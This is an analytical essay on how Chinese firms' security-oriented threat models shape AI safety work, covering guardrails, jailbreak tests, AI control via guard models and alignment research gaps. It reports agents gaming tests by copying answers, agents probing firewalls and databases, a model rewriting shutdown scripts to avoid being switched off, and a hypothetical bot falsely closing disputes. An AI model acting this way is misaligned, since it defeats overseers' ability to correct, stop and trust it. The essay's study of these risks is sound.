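Baidu sells checks on questions and answers to companies with their own models, along with access to its red-line knowledge base. This covers subjects such as national leaders, the political system and assessments of government policy. Customers can fine-tune their models on this approved material and have the models draw on it when answering. Baidu says the aim is accurate and politically neutral answers. A customer that lacks political expertise can buy Baidu's judgment of what its chatbot may say about the government.

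The white paper also describes ways to keep customers' data private and prevent model theft, including encryption and isolated computing environments. These are conventional security goals, in which the model is property to protect rather than a possible source of harm.

The phone maker Vivo, a customer, named Baidu Security its best security technology partner at its 2025 developer conference for a product that protects models running on devices, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *How Baidu's Large‑Model Security Guard Won Vivo's Top Security Partner Award*. The award shows that Vivo is satisfied with the product, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the product stops.

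### From the model to the software around it

Baidu's blue team later criticised this style of testing in *LLM应用安全探索*, a set of slides by team member Gao Lei from 2024 or later. According to Gao, testers relied on a large, fixed stock of old questions, mostly about content compliance. They were slow to adopt new attacks, and they tested the language model but ignored the system it was connected to. Fixed questions are natural if the goal is to pass an official assessment. The requirements Gao cites include an acceptable answer in at least 90% of sampled cases.

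The newer approach keeps adding attack templates and test data, including false military reports and disputes in the news. It also looks for ordinary software flaws that an attacker can reach through the chatbot. Gao's examples include a shared conversation that steals a user's login credentials, a command that lets an attacker into the provider's internal network, and access to another user's data. Such flaws arise when other software acts on the model's output without enough checking, or when the model has permissions it should not have. Standard attacks may miss these flaws because the model does not pass them on, so the team first finds phrasings that the model tends to accept.

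This is a return to what security labs do best. It is also useful for agents, since a model with tools can act on a bad answer.

### Independent tests of ERNIE

In 2023, when ERNIE's chatbot was new, outside researchers compared its usage rules with those of OpenAI, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, then asked five questions in each of ten prohibited categories (Deng, Liu and colleagues, *MasterKey*, 2023). ERNIE was the only one with an explicit rule against harming national security and unity, and it enforced that rule. It also blocked political campaigning, which its written policy did not mention. It neither prohibited nor blocked unqualified legal, medical and financial advice.

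The team then translated 20 jailbreak prompts into Chinese and tried them on ERNIE with 20 harmful questions. On average 6.45% of attempts succeeded, compared with 14.51% for Bard and 13.63% for Bing Chat in a much larger English test. The gap does not establish that ERNIE was safer, because the ERNIE test was small and, as Deng and colleagues had warned, translation could spoil a jailbreak's subtlety. They kept the test small because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. The suspensions may be more informative than the success rate, since they made it harder to keep trying, whatever the quality of the filters.

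*Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (2024) looked for bias rather than jailbreaks. It used six sentence templates for each of 240 social groups and asked ERNIE for ten completions per prompt. ERNIE returned 14,131 of a possible 14,400. Its filters evidently let nearly all of these prompts through, so any protection against stereotypes had to come from the model's training.

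Both studies used early versions of ERNIE, so neither shows how ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu described in February 2026, would perform. Baidu's report on that model has sections on language, vision and audio benchmarks, but no chapter on safety.

### Alignment and loss of control

The white paper uses "alignment" to mean training a model to prefer the answers people approve of, while the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* uses "cross-modal alignment" to mean learning which words belong with which images and sounds. The report's chapter on post-training concentrates on speed, stability and difficult problems. It does not explain how Baidu would notice that a model was earning rewards without doing the task.

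The white paper groups risks under data, the model as an asset, content and business operations. None of these covers a model that deceives its developers or resists correction, and neither the white paper nor Gao's slides reports an experiment on such behaviour. Baidu's researchers may have published such work elsewhere, perhaps under the ERNIE team's name.

Baidu promised in the China AI Industry Alliance's 2024 commitments to research uncontrollable agents. Gao's work on excessive permissions comes closest to that research, but the danger in Gao's slides is an outsider who takes control of the system through the model.

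## 360: a security company that builds models, and Zhou Hongyi on AI risk

360 (三六零) made its name with antivirus software and later added language models, whereas Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Baidu hired security staff to protect some other business. 360 wants to be "the safest AI innovator", according to its annual environmental, social and governance report, *2025年度环境、社会和公司治理（ESG）报告* (2026).

The ESG report mentions an AI research institute, a vulnerability research institute and a security cloud team, but does not specify which of them makes 360's own models safe. The founder, Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎), is chairman and general manager, so all three presumably answer to him in the end.

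### A security company that lives on advertising

Most of 360's money comes from elsewhere. Its antivirus program, browser and search engine attract users, and the company sells advertisers access to them. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from 王 (2026), in *费用下降叠加投资收益增长，360上半年扣非净利1.53亿元*:

| Business | Revenue (million yuan) | Share of total | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
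| Advertising | 2,075 | 50% | −1% |
| Games, subscriptions and similar services | 1,226 | 29% | +35% |
| Cameras, doorbells and other devices | 347 | 8% | −1.5% |
| Security | 310 | 7% | +22% |

360 doesn't report its AI revenue separately. Some of it is probably in the second row, which includes subscriptions.

The company's general-purpose model, 360 Zhinao (360智脑), has more than 100 billion parameters and runs inside its browser, search engine and office software. Nano AI, a search agent, infers what a user wants, splits the job into steps, calls tools and delivers a finished result. 360 added Nano Work, a platform for office agents, in July 2026. The company also builds specialised models for customers and had delivered them in nearly 20 fields by April 2025, according to 三六零's *2024年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案的年度评估报告及2025年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案* (2025).

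Zhou defended the specialised models in an interview with 任 and 杨 (2024), *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*. He argued that because China was short of chips and data, it should fit models to particular jobs instead of only making them bigger. By October 2026 he had said that 360 would not compete on foundation models at all and would concentrate on agent platforms and AI safety.

American export controls may have influenced that choice. In 2020 the US Commerce Department put 360, then usually known as Qihoo 360, on its Entity List on national security grounds. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything that US export rules cover, which makes advanced chips hard to buy directly. The listing doesn't stop 360 from selling its products in China or using models that other developers have published openly. Zhou has advised Chinese companies to train on American hardware for now and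 run the finished models on Chinese chips, but 360 itself would struggle to get the American hardware.

### Using models to control models

Zhou's slogan for model safety is *yi mo zhi mo* (以模制模), "using models to control models". 360's guardrail, Zhidun (智盾), follows this approach. It checks a user's question for risk, uses a separate model trained to give safe replies to handle the reply, and checks the text before the user sees it. If the swindler from earlier asked for a fraud script, the safe-reply model would presumably answer instead of the customer's own model. The design is close to what Ant and Baidu sell.

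A related product, 大模型卫士 (roughly "Large Model Guardian"), combines a guardrail with a system that tests a customer's model for unsafe content. To reduce hallucination, 360 instead uses its search software to give the model documents from the customer's own files to draw on.

The main evidence that these products work is certificates. The Guardian was the first product to pass CAICT's guardrail test, and a laboratory under the Ministry of Public Security gave its test system an "enhanced" grade. A pass shows that a product met some standard, but 三六零, like Baidu, gives no error rates.

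In November 2025 360 published a white paper that sorts the risks of large models into five groups:

- *Infrastructure*: hijacked devices, flaws in suppliers' software, stolen computing power.
- *Content*: hallucinations, prompt injection, and text that is false, illegal or contrary to core values.
- *Data and knowledge bases*: leaks, unauthorised access, misuse of private information.
- *Agents*: unclear security boundaries when an agent calls plug-ins or moves data.
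- *Users' devices*: weak permissions, malicious scripts.

Putting hallucination and prompt injection under "content" is odd, since hallucination is a model's mistake and prompt injection is an attack. An agent that pursues the wrong goal within its permissions doesn't fit any of the five groups. Elsewhere 360 lists "agents out of control" among the problems the Guardian solves, but it doesn't explain how.

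### Agents that defend networks, and one that finds flaws

360's security agents process alerts from customers' computers, a job that human analysts used to do. A security model, trained on data 360 has collected over 20 years of fighting malware, plans the work and issues commands. More than 100 specialised agents look for intruders, judge which alerts matter and trace attacks to their source. To deal with a known flaw, an operator only has to enter its catalogue number. 360 says it has tested or used the security model at 500 customers, but this figure doesn't show how many intruders the model caught.

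360's best claim to an advantage is its data, because few AI developers have anything similar to train on. The company can draw on alerts from 1.5 billion devices, and says it has identified 60 foreign hacking groups of the kind states usually sponsor, or 98% of all those found in China.

In June 2026, 360 introduced two stronger systems in answer to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in widely used software. Tulongfeng (图龙锋) searches for flaws, while Yitianzhen (仪天阵) automates defence on the assumption that an intruder is already inside the network. According to Quartz (2026), Zhou admitted that Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind in basic ability, but said 360 could make up the difference with security knowledge, data on past flaws and automation. Tencent's Xuanwu lab also got much more out of a Chinese model by building a better system around it, which supports the idea.

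At the launch, 360 said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The rest weren't necessarily false alarms, because confirmation takes time, but Reuters couldn't verify the figures. By November the total exceeded 15,000, according to a broker's note summarised in 中财网's *三六零费用管控见效 AI安全登顶全球榜单* (2026). The same note reports that Tulongfeng scored 99.4% on CyberGym, which measures the share of known flaws a system can reproduce. Xuanwu's Atuin scored 84.0% on the same benchmark. Tulongfeng's score is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well the system finds unknown flaws. 360 seems to have published no comparable test for Yitianzhen.

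360's products have had ordinary security failures too. In March 2026 its agent Security Lobster exposed a private key, the secret that lets a server prove its identity. A thief could have used it to impersonate the server and read users' traffic. 360 blamed a mistake in the release and revoked the certificate, according to DoNews' *360*, a page of headlines about the company. Five days later DoNews reported that the founder of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, had confirmed a serious flaw that 360 had found in it.

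### Zhou's warnings, 2023 to 2025

At a national computer security conference in October 2023, Zhou divided the risks of large models into short-, medium- and long-term ones and called the short-term ones the most urgent, Sina reported. In the same speech, he presented 360's model security products and said the biggest obstacle to industry's adoption of AI was the difficulty of making a safe and usable model.

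In an interview on 31 July 2024, Zhou distinguished weaknesses in AI models from their use by criminals, who could have AI write attack software or build phishing sites. He told China Daily (2024) that conventional defences could not keep up, so defenders needed AI as well.

At a forum in Tianjin in May 2025, Zhou still worried about hackers stealing business secrets and customers' data through ordinary software flaws, but he also warned about AI agents. 环球网's *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (2025) reports his warning that an agent that hallucinates or is manipulated through prompt injection could now send an important email by mistake or stop a production line. Zhou also asked regulators to leave room for innovation.

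Two months later he gave speeches on consecutive days. The first discussed the risks of agents and presented 360's agents, browser and search, according to the summary in 360 Tech Engineering's *Why Specialized AI Agents Will Outpace General Ones* (2025). The second discussed cyberwarfare between states and attacks that use AI, and ended with 360's security service, according to 360 Tech Engineering's *How AI and Big Data Are Redefining Global Cybersecurity* (2025). Both summaries come from the company's technical account, which may explain why its products are so prominent.

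### 2026: from confused agents to determined ones

Zhou's language became stronger in 2026. In March, as a member of China's top political advisory body, he called for security agents on a large scale. He told 马 in *《环球时报》采访全国政协委员、360集团创始人周鸿祎:智能体或改变网络安全格局* that AI's own risks grow once a company connects it to its business systems. At the Tulongfeng launch in June, he spoke about national rivalry. He feared "one-way transparency", in which Americans with a tool like Mythos could examine Chinese systems at will while China could not examine theirs. He said such tools were useful for both attack and defence.

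In July, Zhou called AI agents a "new species" and said their misuse and loss of control over them were worldwide concerns (东方财富网, *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026*, 2026). In September, he asked for controls that let people audit an agent, intervene in its work and block it (第一财经, *周鸿祎呼吁网安行业尽快形成AI漏洞发现、自动化防御和智能体安全体系*, 2026).

Zhou gives his fullest account of AI risk in a long interview from 14 October 2026, 钛媒体's *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全*. He says that loss of control is certain and only the amount of harm is in doubt. He adds that an escaped mouse is merely lost while an escaped tiger is dangerous, and gives four reasons to think AI is becoming a tiger. First, models have turned into agents that can operate real equipment. Second, Mythos and similar systems find flaws faster than people do. Third, developers can copy hackers' experience into agents, and although a perfect human hacker is rare, anyone with a fairly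 good artificial one can make a thousand copies. Fourth, AI companies are working on systems that improve themselves, though Zhou concedes that nobody has a mature method yet.

Zhou's explanation of why AI would cause harm is the part of his view that has changed most since the Tianjin speech. He now distinguishes misuse by bad people and random error from a third kind of failure, which he considers the most likely. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a goal, and he argues that a strong enough goal overrides the model's moral training, much as polite people loot a supermarket after a week without food. The agent does not need to be conscious for this to happen. It may take ten steps towards a goal that people gave it, and one of those steps may harm them.

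Zhou says that in 360's safety tests, an agent that found the answers in another directory would copy them instead of doing the work. He also says that OpenClaw agents running on the company's internal network probed the firewall and tried to manipulate databases, apparently to finish their tasks. Zhou considers keeping OpenClaw inside a company more dangerous than a virus, so 360 did not use OpenClaw's architecture for Nano Work.

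These are anecdotes. Zhou doesn't name the models or say how often they misbehaved, and 360 does not seem to have published the tests. But the behaviour is plausible, since TC260's framework, published a month earlier, lists the same kind of rule-breaking, and Zhou cites similar incidents at American companies.

Zhou's claim that loss of control is "certain" is harder to defend. An agent that copies answers has misbehaved, but its operators can still stop and correct it. If every such incident counts as loss of control, then it has already happened many times and predicting it adds little. If the term means that people can no longer reliably stop the system, Zhou's examples don't show that it is inevitable. He seems to know this, since he also says that the worst outcomes are probably not possible today.

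### Open models and American alarm

Zhou has hardly changed his position on open-source models. In April 2025 he told investors that China should keep its models open because this makes them easier to adopt (三六零's *关于参加2024年度沪市主板人工智能专题集体业绩说明会情况的公告* (2025)). By October 2026 he was saying open source would "absolutely" win, and imagined Chinese models spreading from developing countries to American institutions, then to homes, robots and cars. 360 has acted on this view in a small way by publishing the weights of 360ZhiNao's 7-billion-parameter model, 360Zhinao2-7B-Base.

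Zhou is suspicious of American companies that emphasise AI's dangers. A September 2026 video in his column, 新浪财经's *为什么越有钱的公司越喊“AI不安全”？* (2026), asks why the richest companies shout loudest that AI is unsafe. In the October interview, he answers that they want publicity, rules that keep out latecomers, and tougher sanctions on China. He thinks they exaggerate the risk but aren't lying about it. He also says some people in China see the whole subject as an American trap, a view he rejects.

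This is in tension with his warning about artificial hackers. Zhou says that people will be unable to resist automated attacks, yet he treats the misuse of open models as a problem that defenders can contain. Both could be true if defensive AI keeps up with offensive AI, but then much depends on who has the defensive AI. 360 restricts access to its own best tool, Tulongfeng. In the Gartner analysis *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品,引发在华企业非对称AI风险*, Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026) write that only selected Chinese partners can use it, and warn that other companies in China are left exposed. Restricting a tool that finds thousands of flaws is sensible, but Zhou criticises roughly the same approach when Americans propose it for models.

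### What Zhou gains from fear

Zhou's company sells security, so he benefits if customers expect to be attacked. It's unclear how much he benefits, because security brings in only about 7% of 360's revenue. But the advertising business isn't growing, and total revenue fell 3.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 三六零's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). Security is one of the two businesses that could replace advertising.

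In its ESG report, 360 says that commercial customers have limited demand for its security products and that it struggles to make money from its technical strength. Fear among customers would greatly help it sell more. The report also lists the growing need to protect agents as a market opportunity, and AI safety's rise to a matter of national strategy as a policy opportunity. Zhou has also tried to frighten his competitors, with a warning that suits a company selling both models and security. In June 2026, he told them that model developers would "kill" traditional security vendors (钛媒体's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出：AI落地最大的误区，是把先进发动机装在马车上*).

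Zhou's warnings may still be true. He says the American companies have reasons to exaggerate the danger but that it is still real, and the same could be true of him. Some of his remarks also go against his interest. He warns about hallucination, which is a defect in the search and office products that 360 sells, and he says China's models are 20% to 30% behind, which a salesman would not normally volunteer. Those remarks deserve more trust than his claim that only AI can fight AI, which is the least supported part of his argument and also describes the company's own products.

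Zhou's commercial interest probably distorts his proposed remedy more than his diagnosis of the risk. If reinforcement learning produces agents that will do anything to reach a goal, the obvious research topic is how to train them differently. 360 signed the 2024 commitments, which include research on uncontrollable agents, but the academic papers that its ESG report highlights for 2025 are about testing connected devices and about models that handle images and text. For companies with thousands of agents, Zhou proposes AI agents that guard the others and can halt them or shut down the isolated environments in which they run.

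This would help with OpenClaw, because a guard can detect an agent probing a firewall. It would help less with the payment bot that marks disputed payments as settled, since the bot only does what its permissions allow. The guards are also models, and Zhou says all of today's models have the tendency he fears. A guard rewarded for keeping incidents low might learn to overlook some. The shutdown switch is the more reliable half of the proposal if a person, or some simple mechanism outside the model, can use it without going through the guard.

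## How threat models from fraud and hacking shape what gets researched

Security teams usually begin with a threat model, a statement of who or what might cause harm, by what route, and what needs protecting. For a 2,000-yuan transfer to a stranger, the threat might be a swindler who talks a customer into paying, and the asset would be the customer's money. Writing this down helps because no team can guard against everything, but it also determines what the team ignores. Threat models from fraud control and hacking tend to leave out harm that nobody intends.

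Threat modelling doesn't require an outside attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a threat model for misalignment, in which the danger comes from the AI model's own behaviour, and it treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Chinese security units could do the same, but they started with the threats they already knew.

### From an adversary to a budget

The companies don't publish how they choose their safety research. Their tools and papers suggest a sequence of six steps, which works well for fraud and jailbreaks but badly for the payment bot that marks disputed payments as settled:

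| Step | Payment fraud | Jailbroken chatbot | Bot that falsely closes complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A swindler | A user who wants a fraud script | Nobody |
| Asset | Customers' money | The company's registration and reputation | Accurate records |
| Measurable loss | Yuan stolen | Banned answers found in tests | Unknown until someone checks the ledger |
| Metric | Losses per yuan paid | Share of attacks that succeed | No standard one |
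| Product | Risk-control service | Guardrail | Hard to sell separately |
| Budget | Justified by losses avoided | Justified by sales and legal duties | Competes with other model research |

A threat model's choice of adversary has the most influence on what gets researched. Staff who look for attackers find people trying jailbreaks, and can write tests that imitate them. Choosing which assets to protect steers research towards data protection, because customer records and model weights have an owner and a rough price. Counting losses steers it towards abuse prevention, because fraud victims complain and fake accounts created in bulk are easy to count.

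Metrics let managers track progress. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, for instance, reports a success rate for each kind of attack, which engineers can try to halve before the next release. A lower rate makes a guardrail easier to sell, and sales help pay for more experts on attackers, who then write the next threat model.

Harm that starts with the model can also be measured. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. But even Gray Swan, which tests for both cheating and misuse, has covered misuse more widely. Its tracker has cheating results for only 20 models, compared with 54 for safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

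### What a fraud filter teaches its engineers

Suppose a payment company handles 1,000,000 payments and 0.1% of them are fraudulent. Its filter catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments:

- Frauds caught: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- False alarms: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- Precision, the share of alarms that are right: 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

Only about one in twelve of the filter's alarms is correct, despite its apparent accuracy, because honest payments outnumber frauds 999 to 1. If the engineers made it catch every fraud, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 9%. If they instead cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, that share would rise to 47%. People who work on fraud therefore learn to worry about false alarms at least as much as missed cases.

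The company still has to decide when to block a payment. Let *p* be the probability that it is fraudulent, *C* the cost of wrongly blocking an honest payment, and *L* the loss from missing a fraud. Blocking costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, because it does damage only if the payment is honest. Letting the payment through costs *pL*. The company should block when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

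If a missed fraud costs 2,000 yuan and a wrong block costs 20 yuan in lost fees and annoyance, the threshold is 20/2,020, or about 1%. The average alarm has an 8% chance of being right, so the company should act on it. If wrong blocks drive customers to a rival and cost 300 yuan each, the threshold rises to 13% and the company should let the average flagged payment through. Alipay's extra checks, such as face recognition, lower *C*, so Alipay can intervene on weaker evidence.

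A guardrail makes the same sort of decision about a chatbot's answers. Alibaba's governance lab similarly scored its Oyster model by the user's satisfaction minus twice the risk. The rule is sensible, but it assumes that the company can estimate *p* from past cases, that *L* is limited and roughly known, and that the company makes the decision often enough for averages to matter.

### When the model is the source of harm

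A payment filter looks for unusual customers or payments. If the harm comes from an AI model's training, an honest customer may ask an innocent question and get a polite answer, so the filter has nothing unusual to detect.

A model's failures are also connected. Most of the people behind a million payments have nothing to do with each other, so one swindler affects only a small part of the total. But one model may answer all of a company's customers. If it has learned to behave badly, every copy will behave the same way, and the company can't count on most cases being harmless.

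Missing labels are another problem. Suppose the payment bot falsely closes 1,000 of 100,000 disputes but only 30 customers notice. The company would record a failure rate of 0.03% when the true rate is 1%. A filter trained on those 30 complaints would learn which failures customers notice rather than which disputes the bot falsely closed. Daily retraining works well for Alipay's fraud model, but here it would repeat the error every day.

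An audit could reveal the false closures: if staff checked a random 1,000 closed disputes against the ledger, they would expect to find about ten, enough to show that something was wrong. This works only because the ledger shows which closures were false. There is no such record of whether a model hid an ability during a test, and a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than with customers.

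The rule for blocking is least useful when one failure is irreversible. As *L* grows, the threshold *C*/(*C* + *L*) approaches zero. For a failure a billion times as harmful as a wrong block, the threshold is about one in a billion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely, so anyone applying the rule has to block almost everything or guess.

If a company loses control of a model, it also has no chance to learn from the failure. Fraud teams improve through many small losses, using each new kind of scam as training data the next day. Nuclear engineers can't learn from repeated meltdowns, so they rely on safety margins and independent barriers. An AI company worried about losing control of a model would need similar habits, which fraud departments have had little reason to develop.

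### SingGuard-NSFA and the security triad

Categories inherited from information security influenced Ant Group's guardrail for AI agents. Ant's AI Security Lab based it on the field's three classic goals, which security engineers call the CIA triad: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something. Integrity means that data and systems stay correct and nobody changes them without permission. Availability means that a service works when people need it.

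According to *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), the lab's technical report, the name stands for "Not-Secure-For-Agents". The lab divided the threats into seven domains and 185 variants:

| Goal under threat | Domains |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Stealing sensitive information; leaking it in a response |
| Integrity | Malicious code and cyberattacks; dangerous operations and tool abuse |
| Availability | Resource abuse, such as requests that make an agent run without end |
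| All three | Prompt injection and jailbreaks; responses containing dangerous commands or attack procedures |

The lab left out pornography, violence and drugs because it wanted to protect what an agent does rather than police what a model says. This departs from content compliance, but 160 of the 185 variants concern requests to the agent, and only 25 concern its responses. The lab wanted to stop attacks as early as possible, so the guardrail first checks the request for an attacker's intent, then checks the response as a backstop.

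The guardrail also covers only risks that are visible in a single message, which keeps it easy to install and fast, with a delay of about 50 milliseconds. The lab compared the guardrail's coverage with lists from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks. It covers eight of the ten listed risks for language-model applications, but only eight of the 17 listed threats to agents. The omissions include failures that spread between agents and misinformation caused by hallucination.

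The single-message rule also affected the test data. The lab screened examples from five public benchmarks and kept only the 562 whose risk could be identified from a single request. Of these, 158 came from a benchmark that records whole sequences of an agent's actions. The lab kept only the part of each sequence that carried the risk, either the user's request or an injected instruction, and discarded the rest, including the agent's actions.

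All four versions of the guardrail reached an F1 score of at least 94% on the lab's own benchmarks, and the largest scored 91.29% on the public examples. These results are strong, and on the lab's own tests they are 6 to 12 points better than the best rival's. But attacks make up 46% of the request benchmark and are surely far rarer in ordinary use.

The fraud arithmetic shows roughly how much this matters. A guardrail with 94% precision and 94% recall (the share of attacks it catches) on that benchmark would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless requests. If only 0.1% of a million real requests were attacks, it would catch 940 of them and raise about 52,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 2%. The true precision may well be higher, because a benchmark's harmless requests can be harder to judge than everyday ones. Still, a company would need to measure it before letting the guardrail interrupt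 customers' payments.

Deception by a model would fit best under integrity. The payment bot, for example, violates integrity by making the company's records false. But security engineers usually look for unauthorized changes, and the bot has permission. A model that hides an ability from its evaluators is even harder to classify, since it leaks no secret, alters no record and keeps the service running.

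A security unit could extend integrity to cover whether a model's reports to its overseers are true, which might be an easy way to take up the subject. The single-message rule would still be an obstacle, because a lie can look exactly like a true statement. Labelling would also be a problem. Seven language models voted on each of the lab's benchmark samples, and although they can recognise an attack from its wording, they can't tell from wording alone whether a refund was sent.

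*AgentDoG* (2026), another guardrail framework for agents, has more promising categories. It sorts each risk by its source, how the agent fails and the resulting harm. Deception could then count as a way of failing, whether it came from a hidden instruction or the model's training.

Ant could probably extend its guardrail to detect deception without rebuilding it. Each new risk needs only a small extra classifier, and the lab found that going from 5 classifiers to 50,000 added 9 milliseconds. It would be harder to collect confirmed examples of deception and to give the guardrail more than one message at a time.

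### Do security units cause the gap?

The categories clearly influence what a tool like SingGuard-NSFA can find. A stronger claim is that Chinese companies do little alignment research *because* security units handle model safety. If that were true, we would expect developers without such units to do more alignment research than companies with them.

Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors misuse and loss-of-control risks with benchmarks and red teaming. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, Concordia AI found that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. This is what one would expect if developers paid more attention to attackers than to the risk of losing control of their own models.

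Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers worldwide. On one test of safeguards, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 and 20% scored below 60, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. On MASK, a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80, while 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Honesty was evidently a weak point, although the tests have different scales, so the scores don't prove that safeguards were better.

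The platform covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as Chinese developers. If the split is worldwide, security units at Alibaba or Ant can't be its main cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) supports this. Existential safety, which includes keeping control of very capable systems, was the industry's weakest area, and no company scored above a C−.

The grades are a rough guide. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents, and that Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey. A company that does good research but doesn't publicize it would get a poor grade. The institute has also long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, so its reviewers may be strict on this subject.

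DeepSeek is a useful comparison because it came out of a hedge fund, not a payments or security business. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise the findings. The model was considerably safer than its predecessor, but jailbreaks that adapted to its responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the risk.

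In tests, the model also rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off, in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Guardrails, a tool from the security tradition, can therefore reduce some harm that starts with the model, though 12% would be an alarming failure rate for an off switch. Concordia AI urges caution because the model often seemed to detect that it was in a shutdown test. The rates in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

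Alibaba offers a closer comparison, since its security-minded governance lab and its Qwen model team work in the same company and under the same laws. Both groups' training papers dealt with needless refusals, and neither tested for deception. This suggests that a team's place in the company doesn't decide what it researches, because otherwise the Qwen team should publish noticeably more about a model's own goals. Baidu's report on ERNIE 5.0 doesn't include tests for deception either.

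Some security researchers have also studied problems that attackers don't cause. Baidu's X-Lab studied the effects of rain and blur, and Tencent's Xuanwu lab studied bad decisions by coding agents. Security training evidently makes such work less common but doesn't prevent it.

### Developers without security units

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is the best example of a developer that studies both hostile use of AI and systems that escape control. With Concordia, it published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025. The February 2026 update of its risk analysis, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, proposes defences against both risks. An earlier edition tested for deception, self-replication and collusion between models. The laboratory's lack of a fraud department may have little to do with the range of its research, since it also has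 public funding and a research mission.

Commercial developers without security units look weaker on safety. Zhipu AI, a university spin-off, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but AI Frontiers wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. When ByteDance announced an alignment department in October 2026, Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) relayed a report that it would be the first at a Chinese frontier laboratory. If that is right, neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu had one, even though neither had an established security division that could have impeded it.

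A company's departments don't necessarily show what it researches. In October 2026 Concordia AI featured DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from cheating for rewards, which is alignment work. A proper test would count papers by developer and subject, then adjust for the number of researchers, but nobody appears to have published such a count. The available cases suggest that companies without security units do somewhat more research on a few topics, but this is not enough to show that the units cause the difference.

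### Compliance, compute and staff

Regulation explains much of the pattern. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not an independent research priority. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the developers' priorities, though some safety institutes were giving it more attention.

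Paul Triolo was more hopeful after the same conference. He wrote that *anquan* had usually meant public safety and social stability, with less attention to loss of control, but that this was beginning to change. President Xi Jinping spoke about AI safety there, and another contributor, Kristy Loke, noted that Xi distinguished risks internal to AI systems from external ones. This is close to the distinction between a model that goes wrong and a person who attacks or misuses it. Triolo and Samm Sacks made a similar point about China's safety community on Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC*, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since Triolo was one of the speakers.

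The two accounts are compatible because they mostly concern different organizations. Graylin's finding is about companies that build models for sale, while Triolo's best examples are Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and an institute in Beijing. Graylin and colleagues also found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release. New thinking at the institutes could therefore take years to affect the daily work of a security unit at Tencent or Ant.

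Official priorities are mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026 and that TC260 now has a working group dedicated to AI safety. In September 2026, AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that policymakers had already been preparing for some of these dangers.

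These changes may help show whether regulation or inherited threat models do more to shape research. If regulation does, companies should begin testing for deception and resistance to shutdown once official tests include them. If inherited threat models do, security units will probably turn the new requirements into familiar work, such as permission checks and injection tests. Zhuque's use of "loss-of-control risks" for agents that exceed their permissions is an early sign of this.

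A shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave Chinese developers with less capacity for safety testing. They wanted the restrictions lifted, so they had a reason to say this, but the argument is plausible. A shortage could explain why companies do less testing overall, but not why they focus on jailbreaks rather than deception, since researchers can study both on small models. Ant's lab had enough resources to use 74 open models to generate training data for its guardrail.

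Staffing is harder to separate from the claim about security units, because staff pass on the threat model, and a department full of fraud analysts will notice fraud. But Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and identified 11 key research groups. A company that wanted to study misalignment could presumably have hired from those groups, so a shortage of experts can't be the whole reason.

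Regulation and commercial demand probably explain most of the companies' focus on misuse and content. Security units seem to have a stronger effect on the form of the work: the categories in a guardrail, the examples in a benchmark, and the habit of treating a bad output as the result of a bad input.

### The case for dealing with attackers first

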